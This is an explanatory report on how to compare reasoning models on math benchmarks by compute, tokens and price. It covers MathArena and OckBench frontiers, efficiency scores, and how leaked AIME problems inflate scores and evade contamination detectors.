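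The larger problem is that every rival had one attempt per problem. The fair comparison is with ZAYA1-8B's single-attempt row, where the model achieves an impressive result, beating DeepSeek-R1-0528 on both contests with about a fiftieth of the active parameters. The Markovian RSA row has the same advantage of multiple attempts against one that Grok 3's vote had over o3-mini-high, although Zyphra names the method and reports both of its own scores. With Markovian RSA, ZAYA1-8B leads GPT-5 High by 1.3 points on HMMT, which is less than half a problem and took about 46 times as many tokens.

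DeepSeek-V3.2 compares better with ZAYA1-8B than R1-0528 does. It needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per AIME problem by the simple rule, close to ZAYA1-8B's 1.0 × 10¹⁵ before counting the tails, and it scores higher on both contests. The method does narrow the accuracy gap to such models, as Zyphra claims, but at this setting ZAYA1-8B's low number of active parameters no longer keeps the compute per problem low.

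*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports token use better by printing the average count in brackets after each score, which takes little space. Readers can see that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version trained with looser length limits, scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 with 23,000 tokens, while the standard model scored 93.1% with 16,000.

### What a complete report contains

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, set out rules for this kind of accounting in August 2026. They divide the total cost of a method into generation and evaluation, and evaluation into three parts:

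total = generation + (signal + control + decision)

"Signal" means scoring attempts, for example with a second model. "Control" means deciding whether to continue, and "decision" means choosing the answer. The total includes discarded attempts and any trial runs needed to set up the method. Two methods with the same number of attempts can therefore have very different totals. For instance, comparing every pair among 64 attempts takes 2,016 comparisons.

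All these parts need a common unit, such as operations or dollars. Elapsed time, throughput and peak memory can't be added to that total, so Hariri and colleagues want those three listed separately. ZAYA1-8B has its clearest advantage in memory, because its 8 billion parameters fit on much smaller hardware than the 671 billion of either DeepSeek model, however many tokens it generates.

The ZAYA1-8B paper recommends plotting the complete method's score against the total compute it uses. One of the paper's own charts compares voting with selection by a second model, but its axis counts only attempts and omits the second model's work, a limitation stated in the caption. Every method chooses from the same stored attempts, so the chart can show which one chooses best, but not which one makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

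Their experiments also show why a report has to name the selection rule. They collected 80 attempts per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 120 contest problems. A vote among all 80 raised the model's score from 75.6% to 78.3%. Choosing the attempt with the highest average token probability used the same number of tokens but lowered the score to 65.8%.

The table applies these rules to Markovian RSA at the 40K/4K setting. The last two rows are additions that readers need in order to tell what the method itself contributes.

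| What to report | Markovian RSA, 40K/4K |
|---|---|
| Attempts and stages | 16 attempts in each of three stages |
| Token caps | 40,000 per attempt, 4,000 per tail |
| How the method reaches its answer | No selection; the score averages the last round |
| Tokens written | About 740,000 per problem |
| Tokens read | Not reported; up to about 512,000 by the settings |
| Work by other models | None |
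| Parameters | 0.7 billion active, 8 billion in total |
| Elapsed time | Reported only for a lighter setting |
| Variation between complete reruns | Not reported |
| One attempt by the same model | 88.3% on AIME, 82.7% on HMMT |
| A plain vote with the same budget | Not reported |

Measuring how much Markovian RSA's results vary requires repeating the whole procedure, because its final attempts all draw on the same earlier ones. Hariri and colleagues point out that attempts which depend on one another cannot stand in for independent runs. They also recorded how often attempts reached the token cap, which any such report should include. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 16% of attempts reached a cap of 81,920 tokens at high effort, and none did at low effort.

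## MathArena and OckBench: comparing many models by price or by tokens

A buyer choosing among dozens of models needs a chart that compares them on the same problems and by the same measure, either price or tokens. Two public projects, MathArena and OckBench, publish such charts. MathArena puts dollars on the horizontal axis and OckBench puts tokens there, and this choice can reverse the order of two models.

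### How to draw a Pareto frontier

In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues ran models on 130 problems from AIME, HMMT and two similar tournaments, BRUMO and CMIMC. Their chart plots each model's average accuracy against the average cost of running it once through a contest. A red line traces the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other is both cheaper and more accurate.

A model is on the frontier if it scores higher than every cheaper model. The table applies this test to nine of the models. Its price column shows the cost divided by the number of tokens written in an average contest of 32.5 problems.

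| Model | Cost per contest | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Implied price per million tokens | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | $0.10 | 54.6% | 6,369 | $0.48 | yes |
| Grok 4 Fast | $0.18 | 90.6% | 12,277 | $0.45 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.21 | 89.3% | 23,597 | $0.27 | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.22 | 88.3% | 17,426 | $0.39 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.22 | 80.4% | 44,214 | $0.15 | no |
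| GPT-5, high effort | $4.83 | 91.3% | 15,390 | $9.70 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5.02 | 79.5% | 16,133 | $9.60 | no |
| Grok 4 | $7.56 | 90.4% | 16,697 | $13.90 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $9.09 | 77.3% | 19,157 | $14.60 | no |

Balunovic and colleagues count three models on the frontier, all from xAI and OpenAI, consistent with the three here. Between $0.18 and $4.83, the best score stays at 90.6% because no model in that range beats Grok 4 Fast. A sloping line between the two points would suggest intermediate options that do not exist.

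Grok 4 costs 42 times as much as Grok 4 Fast and scores 0.2 points lower, so it is off the frontier. Models can miss the frontier by very different amounts. GPT-OSS-120B misses it by three cents and 1.3 points, and a buyer could reasonably choose it anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs 50 times as much as Grok 4 Fast and scores 13 points lower.

A small difference in accuracy can also put a model on the frontier. GPT-5 is there because of a 0.7-point lead over Grok 4 Fast, which is well within the margin of error. If the lead is real, it amounts to about a fifth of a problem per contest, and each extra correct answer costs roughly $20. The frontier also depends on which contests are included. On HMMT alone, Grok 4 scored 92.5%, Grok 4 Fast 91.7% and GPT-5 88.3%. If the contests cost similar amounts to run, Grok 4 would join the frontier for HMMT and GPT-5 would drop off it.

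### The 2026 chart and its estimated costs

By May 2026, MathArena had added written proofs, research problems and other tasks. The chart in *Beyond Benchmarks* shows expected cost per problem, averaged over these benchmarks. Few models have run on all of them, so the team estimates the missing costs with a simple formula:

log(cost of model m on benchmark b) = μ_m + β_b

Here μ_m is a cost level for the model and β_b is an adjustment for the benchmark. The software chooses the values that best fit the known costs, then uses those values to estimate the missing costs. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per AIME problem and 40 cents per proof. If a second model costs 30 cents per AIME problem and has not attempted the proofs, the formula predicts $1.20 per proof.

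The formula assumes that if one benchmark is four times as expensive as another for one model, it is four times as expensive for every model. This can be very wrong. In *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 5.8 times as many tokens per mathematics problem as per coding problem, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 1.1 times as many. Using Opus's ratio to predict Sonnet's mathematics token count from its coding count gives about 73,000 tokens per problem instead of the actual 14,000. MathArena fits many models at once, which reduces the effect of one unusual model on the others' estimates but cannot correct the estimate for the unusual model itself.

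The vertical axis also shows estimates. The team gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty d and a value α for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))), and a model's expected performance is the average over all questions. The table below instead lists measured scores next to the expected costs.

| Model | Expected cost per problem | Final-answer problems | USA olympiad proofs, 2026 |
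|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | $0.08 | 66.1% | 44.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.56 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.68 | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.84 | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | $1.26 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | $1.44 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.16 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Among these seven models, Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 form the frontier in both columns. They also form it on MathArena's research questions and on its test of whether models try to prove false statements. This agreement is more convincing than a frontier based on one average, although the cost figure covers the whole platform rather than each test.

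The two editions do not show whether using AI for mathematics became more expensive. Grok 4 cost about $0.23 per problem in 2025 and GPT-5.5 costs $1.26 in the newer edition, but the newer average includes longer tasks. The newer edition also lacks more recent models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were covered in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* by November 2026.

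### What a dollar axis mixes together

A dollar axis combines token use with price per token. Grok 4 wrote 1.4 times as many tokens as Grok 4 Fast, and each token cost about 31 times as much. Nearly all of the 42-fold difference in total cost therefore comes from the price per token, so it is a very poor measure of how concisely the models reason.

A lower price per token can also be offset by a higher token count. GPT-OSS-20B costs about half as much per token as GPT-OSS-120B but generates nearly twice as many tokens, so a contest costs about the same with either model, although GPT-OSS-120B scores nine points higher.

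A price per token includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of running the model. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, estimated the running cost of several open models on their own server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Per million tokens, Qwen3-32B cost $0.20 to run and $0.52 to buy from a cloud provider, while Qwen3.6-27B cost $0.18 to run and $3.60 to buy. The estimate assumes a server that is always busy, so part of the gap between price and running cost pays for idle machines. But the two models cost nearly the same to run, so running costs do not explain the sevenfold difference in their prices.

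Prices also depend on the date. In MathArena's 2025 results, DeepSeek-V3.1 cost $1.23 per contest and its successor, V3.2, cost $0.22. V3.2 scored about a point higher and wrote only 6% fewer tokens, so the drop in cost came almost entirely from a lower price per token. The chart doesn't show how much of that lower price came from cheaper computation and how much from a pricing decision.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves roughly every three months, and the cost of matching Grok 4 Fast's score would fall from 18 cents to about 1.4 cents in a year. A chart can go out of date even faster. xAI released Grok 4 Fast about two months after Grok 4, and the 42-fold fall in cost between them would have taken almost a year and a half at Epoch AI's rate.

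Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a 24.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer on MATH 500, a set of contest problems, but only a 3.23-fold fall on AIME 2024. This cost is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The paper also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that token prices at a fixed performance level may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. At the AIME rate, 18 cents would become 5.6 cents after a year, four times the figure from the 13-fold rate. It is therefore better to update an old chart with current prices than with a general rate of decline.

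These rates describe the cheapest way to reach a score, which usually changes when a new model appears, though the prices of existing models may stay the same. A chart that compares an old model at its launch price with a new one at today's price mixes technical progress with price changes that may also apply to the old model.

### What a token axis leaves out

Token counts are unaffected by price changes. Du and colleagues' current results cover 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 problems (100 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 40 in science). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per problem and Opus 4.7 7,481, with nearly the same accuracy. Both cost $25 per million tokens, so the fall in total cost from $143 to $37 came entirely from shorter answers.

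The choice of problems makes such gaps look larger than they would on an ordinary test. Du and colleagues started with a large pool from AIME, LiveCodeBench and other benchmarks, and kept the problems that 10% to 90% of a group of models solved. From those, they chose the problems on which the models' token counts varied most. The benchmark is good for revealing differences in length, but those differences may be smaller on other problems.

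Even on the same problems, tokens and dollars can disagree.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Cost of all 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, max effort | 80.0% | 72,626 | $12.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max effort | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but cost half as much. It ranks worst of the three models by tokens and best by price. One model can also require far more arithmetic per token than another, as the comparison of ZAYA1-8B with DeepSeek-R1 showed.

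Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and each model family has its own. A long number might be one token for one model and several for another. Du and colleagues applied several widely used tokenizers to the complete output of one model and found that the totals differed by at most 10%. Tokenizer differences therefore cannot explain a 26-fold gap, but they are enough to make small gaps meaningless, such as the 3% between GPT-5.4 at medium effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

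Hidden reasoning can cause much larger errors. Many companies charge for reasoning tokens without showing the text, so testers have to rely on the company's count. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the total bill in the median run of a reasoning model, so counting only the visible answer would miss at least 18 of every 19 tokens in that run.

Some of MathArena's counts appear to have this fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 498 output tokens, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3,040. The thinking version scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, almost twice the ordinary version's 27.5%, so the 498-token count almost certainly omits its reasoning.

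OckBench also reports an odd result, with GPT-5.4 averaging fewer tokens per mathematics problem at high effort (659) than at low effort (4,646). Du and colleagues mark failed runs as wrong but exclude them from the average token count, which may explain part of the difference. If long runs fail more often, this method makes a model appear to use fewer tokens than it does.

### Longer answers and better answers

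In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether models that write more also score higher. They ran four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including contest mathematics, science questions, calendar planning and mazes. They averaged five independent runs and counted both reasoning and answer tokens.

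Models that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored 56.0%, compared with 58.7% for Claude, a difference of four answers out of 150.

MathArena's data show the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 24,168 tokens per problem and scored 49.2% on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11,038 tokens and scored 70.0%. The two teams may have given Claude different thinking limits, or one count may have missed some reasoning. Either way, the earlier fivefold gap is not a fixed property of the two models.

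The general finding holds in MathArena's results, where GPT-OSS-20B wrote 3.6 times as many tokens as Grok 4 Fast and scored ten points lower. But a comparison between models cannot show what would happen if one of them wrote more. Models differ in size and training as well as answer length, and a weaker model may score even lower with shorter answers.

### OckBench's score

Du and colleagues combine accuracy and length in a single number, the OckScore:

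OckScore = accuracy − λ × ln(T/C + 1)

Accuracy is a percentage, T is the average number of tokens per problem, and ln is the natural logarithm. Du and colleagues set λ to 10 and C to 10,000. For two models with almost the same accuracy, the calculation goes as follows:

- GPT-5.4, medium effort: 82.0 − 10 × ln(1.318) = 82.0 − 2.8 = 79.2
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max effort: 82.5 − 10 × ln(9.359) = 82.5 − 22.4 = 60.1

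The logarithm limits how fast the penalty grows for very long answers. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers the score by 5.1 points, and no doubling can lower it by more than 6.9. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 19 points lower than a model that costs twice as much to run, so the score is of little use to someone choosing a model by price.

Du and colleagues designed the score so that correctness would matter more than brevity, but a model with far fewer correct answers can still rank higher. GPT-5.5 with no reasoning solved 52 problems (26.0%) in an average of 260 tokens and scored 25.7, while MiniMax-M2.5 solved 89 (44.5%) in an average of 57,346 tokens and scored 25.4.

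Qwen3.5-9B is a more extreme case. It solved 21.5% of the problems but averaged 116,222 tokens and scored −3.9. Empty output on every problem would have scored higher, at zero.

Both reversals depend on λ. GPT-5.5 without reasoning ranks above MiniMax-M2.5 only if λ is above 9.8, and the blank page ranks above Qwen3.5-9B only if λ is above 8.5. First place also depends on λ, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort leading when λ is 10 and the extra-high setting overtaking it below about 8.7.

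Du and colleagues listed 22 pairs of models whose order they thought was clear, such as a newer version above an older one. With λ = 10, the score puts 19 of the pairs in the expected order. Values of λ from about 2 to 6 do slightly better, with up to 20 pairs in order, while a curve fitted to the most efficient models suggests a λ near 20. The overall ranking changes little for λ between 5 and 15, so the score gives a reasonable broad picture. It is much less reliable for comparing two models that are close together, which is when a buyer would most want a single number.

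### The Token Economy Score

Wani and colleagues instead measure what a model gains from reasoning. Their Token Economy Score, or TES, compares a reasoning model with a baseline that does not reason:

TES = (accuracy with reasoning − baseline accuracy) / (tokens with reasoning / baseline tokens)

A five-point gain for five times the tokens gives a TES of 1, which the team treats as breaking even. They acknowledge that this ratio is a convention and that some users will value a point of accuracy more highly. Where possible, the baseline comes from the same model family. Google's Gemini models had no version without reasoning, so the team compared them with the best non-reasoning model from any company. As a result, Gemini's scores partly measure how good the models are in general.

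OckBench's results provide the numbers for two examples:

- GPT-5.4, medium effort: (82.0 − 23.5) / (3,177 / 689) = 58.5 / 4.6 = 12.7
- GPT-5.5, medium effort: (86.0 − 26.0) / (4,692 / 260) = 60.0 / 18.0 = 3.3

GPT-5.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4 and gains slightly more from reasoning, but its TES is about a quarter of GPT-5.4's. This is partly because it writes 48% more tokens when it reasons, but more because it writes so few with reasoning turned off. If its baseline had used 689 tokens, as GPT-5.4's did, with the same accuracy, its TES would have been 8.8. A model can therefore improve its TES by writing more tokens with reasoning turned off.

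The score also favours low effort. The table applies both measures to GPT-5.5, with its no-reasoning setting as the baseline for TES.

| Effort | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | OckScore | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 25.7 | – |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 73.5 | 7.9 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 82.2 | 3.3 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 81.6 | 1.6 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 81.6 | 1.3 |

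Ranking the four reasoning settings by TES reverses their order by accuracy. A high TES shows that turning reasoning on was worthwhile, but it does not identify the best setting. To find that, Wani and colleagues apply the same formula to two effort levels of one model. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium to extra-high effort raised its AIME 2025 score by 2.3 points, with a TES of 1.02, just above break-even. The same change lowered its LiveCodeBench score by half a point. They interpret such losses as overthinking, but half a point is too small to support that.

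Dividing cost by accuracy has a similar weakness. In MathArena's 2025 results, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 15.4% on AIME and HMMT at about 3 cents per contest, or 0.6 to 0.7 cents per correct answer. Grok 4 Fast cost about the same per correct answer but scored 90.6%. Running Maverick six times does not make it as good as Grok 4 Fast, because a user would still need a way to pick out the correct answers.

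### Setting a budget or a target

A comparison can avoid these exchange rates by fixing one quantity and measuring the other. A tester can fix a budget and look for the highest accuracy, or fix an accuracy and look for the lowest cost. With OckBench's data, the two methods give these results:

| Rule | Best choice | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Cost of 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy under 5,000 tokens | GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 |
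| Highest accuracy under $10 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| Fewest tokens for at least 80% | GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| Lowest cost for at least 80% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| Lowest cost for at least 85% | GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 |
| Lowest cost for at least 90% | GPT-5.5, extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 |

Comparing models at a fixed budget suits a user with a set amount to spend, while comparing them at a fixed accuracy suits one whose product must meet a certain standard. An accuracy target rules out any model that misses it, however cheap. A weak model can still win at a fixed budget, but only if the budget is too small for anything better.

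Both methods are sensitive to the choice of target or budget. DeepSeek-V4-Flash meets a target of 82.5% for $4.70. If the target rises to 83%, which requires solving one more problem, the cheapest choice becomes GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which costs six times as much. A one-problem difference could easily be due to chance, so a fair report would give results for several targets or budgets.

A user can also work out what each additional correct answer costs. Moving from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.5 at medium effort adds seven correct answers for an extra $23.50, or about $3.40 each. Raising the effort to extra-high adds eight more for another $51.40, or about $6.40 each. A user who values a correct answer at $5 would therefore choose GPT-5.5 at medium effort.

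## AIME 2024 and 2025: how leaked problems distort a score

A model can answer a problem correctly because its developers trained it on that problem or a close variant, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model could solve the problem without having been trained on it. The comparisons so far don't account for this. Past AIME problems and their solutions are easy to find online, so if a model was trained after an exam, its training data may well include that exam's problems.

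### MathArena's comparison of two years

A model that was trained on one year's problems but not the next year's should do suspiciously well on the older exam. Balunovic and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One exam may be harder than the other, so they used students' results to adjust for difficulty.

Suppose a model scores 60% on the 2025 exam, the same as the top 3% of students. If the top 3% scored 65% in 2024, the model's expected score on that year's exam is also 65%. If it scores 80%, the excess is 15 points.

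Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than expected on AIME 2024, or three to six problems out of 30. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, had the largest excess, nearly 60%, which Balunovic and colleagues call extreme contamination. That figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The model scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, so an excess of 60 points would put its 2024 score at around 90%, while a relative increase of 60% would be an excess of about 20 points.

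The gap between the two years was much smaller on HMMT than on AIME. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. If models were worse at newer contest problems in general, HMMT should have shown a similar gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

An old test can also overstate a model's ability even if the model has never seen the problems. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best, and AIME 2024 was a common test for early reasoning models. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions, but each happens to do better on some of the 30 problems than others, so their scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 will score about 7.5 points above the average, but it will have no expected advantage over the others on a new exam.

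Balunovic and colleagues also count this kind of selection as contamination. Their comparison cannot separate its effect from the effect of training on the problems. HMMT scores don't help separate them, because developers probably used HMMT less than AIME for both selection and training.

The adjustment for difficulty also assumes that exams harder for students are equally harder for models. Across MathArena's 2025 contests, models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Replacing three number theory problems with three combinatorics problems would lower a typical model's AIME score by about two points, regardless of the effect on students' scores. A change of topics could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not 10 to 20 points.

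Results for a longer run of exams are harder to explain by leaks alone. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 without its thinking mode, with 16 attempts per problem. The scores below are not adjusted for difficulty, and the 2026 column covers only the first of that year's two exams.

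| Model | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.0% | 57.3% | 67.9% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% | 75.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9% | 86.0% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 83.8% |

All three models did best on the 2024 exam. If time online were the main cause of high scores, the models should have done at least as well on the 2022 and 2023 exams, which had been online longer, but they did not. The 2024 problems may suit these models, or the heavy use of AIME 2024 as a test may affect scores more than how long it has been online.

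### Close versions of new problems

Testing a model within days of a contest rules out training on the contest itself, but the problems may not be entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, to look for earlier versions. They found close matches for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

The first AIME 2025 problem asks for the bases b, above 9, in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on Quora asks when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model that had learned the answer to that question would only need to add up the bases. Another problem, about a circle inside a trapezoid, has a match with a different area and radius, so recalling the method would help but recalling the answer would not.

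The eight matches are mostly easier problems, and none is among the last five of its exam, where the hardest ones usually are. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the matches do not affect the overall results, which is reasonable for strong models. Knowing all eight would add only 1.3 points to the score of a model that would otherwise solve each one 95% of the time, but 16 points if the model would otherwise solve each one 40% of the time.

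### What AIME 2025 and 2026 show about later models

A new contest is a clean test only for models finished before it took place. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that AIME 2025, held on 6 and 12 February 2025, reduces the risk of contamination for models with earlier training cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues made a similar point in May 2026 about AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Readers can easily overlook this condition when a paper calls these exams "recent".

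A model released in November 2026 came out 21 months after AIME 2025 and nine months after AIME 2026, so its developers could have trained on both. A high score on either exam therefore does not show that the model can solve problems it hasn't seen. A low score still shows a weakness, since prior exposure should only have helped. Equal scores on the two exams would not rule out leakage, because both may have leaked. The next AIME, due in February 2027, will be a better test of this model.

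Even a published cutoff date may not establish whether a model's training data included a test's problems. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning effort, used AIME 2026 because of suspected leaks from the previous year. The exam took place in February 2026, shortly after the January cutoff that Anthropic gives for the models in the study. But a knowledge cutoff usually describes the bulk of a model's training text, and developers may add newer problems in later stages of training.

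So far there is no clear sign that leaks have raised AIME 2025 scores for models in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used the scores of 90 models on MATH-500, an older set of contest problems, to predict their scores on AIME 2025. Models released after the exam did somewhat better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test could miss a modest effect, or a larger one if the newer models had seen more of MATH-500, which would make their predicted scores too high.

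Comparing older and newer models has another weakness, because the newer ones are usually more capable and more likely to have seen the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this by giving each model the same question in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase. The study found that leaks raise scores but seldom change the ranking. However, a model that has learned how to solve the original can use the same method on the paraphrase, so this comparison detects memorised wording better than memorised solutions.

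### How well detectors work

Another way to detect leaks is to examine how a model responds to each problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, contaminated models on purpose and tested ten detectors on them. They split each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, in half and trained only on one half, so a good detector should distinguish the problems used in training from the rest.

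One detector gives the model the first 80% of a question and checks whether it can complete the wording. Another measures how similar the model's repeated answers are. The other eight use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answers, on the theory that these will be higher for problems it has trained on. Some of the eight compare these probabilities with those for a reworded question or from another model.

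The team measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random problem from the training half as more suspicious than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues contaminated ordinary models while turning them into reasoning models. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model, with or without solutions to the test problems. Including those solutions raised its average score on the six benchmarks from 38.4% to 47.2% and its AIME 2024 score from 23.5% to 32.7%.

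Five of the ten detectors performed close to chance even at this point, with AUROCs between 49% and 56%. The best, LiRA, reached 89%. The team then trained the contaminated model further with reinforcement learning on other problems, and the detectors that had worked became much less accurate.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (compares with another model) | 89.1% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
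| Loss (average token probability) | 75.5% | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| Min-K% (least likely tokens) | 75.0% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Max-K% (most likely tokens) | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The leaked problems still raised the model's score after 64 steps of reinforcement learning. It averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning but never saw the test solutions. However, its confidence had become similar on both halves of the benchmarks.

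Wang and colleagues trace this to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the model. The Loss detector's AUROC fell by 14 points with clipping and by 2 points without it. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, so they could hide a leak without meaning to.

In the other experiments, the team added the leak at the end by training four finished reasoning models only on worked solutions to half of each benchmark.

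| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after | LiRA, average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.3% → 61.7% | 33.3% → 51.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.7% → 58.9% | 39.3% → 42.6% | 52.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 29.2% → 30.5% | 21.7% → 33.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.8% → 77.8% | 44.4% → 64.6% | 65.6% |

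Two of the models gained 15 to 20 points on both exams, but LiRA was only a little better than guessing at detecting the leaked problems. The training made the models more confident about both the leaked problems and similar ones they had never seen, so detectors based on unusual confidence cannot distinguish between them.

AIME is also too small for this kind of detection. With 15 leaked problems and 15 others, a detector that guesses at random will have an AUROC between about 29% and 71% in 95% of tests, so a single AIME result of 65% is little evidence that a detector works. Outsiders also rarely know which problems are clean enough to serve as a comparison, and many companies hide the reasoning text that the detectors would analyse.

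Wang and colleagues ask developers to release versions of their models from earlier stages of training. These would help outsiders detect leaks that reinforcement learning later hides. They would do little to expose a leak in the last stage, unless outsiders could compare the model's scores just before and after that stage.

### Removing known overlaps

When the training data are public, a researcher can search them for the test problems. Shen and colleagues did this in a November 2026 study of how a large model can help a small one by passing on its internal representation of a question. They trained on DAPO-Math-17k, a public collection of about 17,000 problems from 2025, and planned to test on 135 AIME problems. They found that 53 of these overlapped with their training data and two with their validation data, which they used to choose among versions of the model. They reported scores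 on all 135 problems and on the 80 without overlap.

| AIME year | Problems in the full set | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 2 |
| 2023 | 30 | 4 |
| 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026, first exam only | 15 | 14 |

Nearly all the overlaps come from 2022 and 2023. One is a 2026 problem that matched a dataset from 2025. Since the dataset predates the exam, it presumably contains an earlier version of the problem, like those Balunovic and colleagues found for AIME 2025.

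Removing the 55 overlapping problems changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. However, the overlapping and remaining problems mostly come from different years, so similar totals could hide an effect. A better check is whether training helped more on the overlapping problems. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 59.2% on the 80 remaining problems, and its published totals imply 59.0% on the overlapping ones. After reinforcement learning on the dataset, it scored 77.0% and 77.2%, respectively. It improved by about 18 points on both, so seeing the exact problems gave it no measurable advantage.

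This agrees with an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who found that adding test problems to a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference. Their contaminated models had learned from worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without showing the model a solution. Shen and colleagues also trained on each problem only once, and more repetition might have had a larger effect.

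Their check covers only the data they added. Qwen3.5 may already have seen any of these problems in its original training, including the 60 from 2024 and 2025 that passed the check.

### What memorised answers would do to a compute curve

A model that remembers an answer does not need to work it out, so it should be able to give it at any token budget. If it remembers the answers to part of a test, its curve should start high and gain less from extra tokens. This is an inference, because the contamination experiments did not measure the whole curve. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested all their models at a single cap of 32,768 tokens.

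The table shows the effect on a hypothetical model that gains 20 points each time its budget quadruples. In the third column, the model has memorised 12 of the 30 problems, a typical mix of easy and hard ones. In the last column, it has memorised only the nine problems it could not otherwise solve at any of these budgets.

| Tokens per attempt | No leak | 12 typical problems memorised | Nine hardest problems memorised |
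|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 46% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 58% | 60% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 64,000 | 70% | 82% | 100% |

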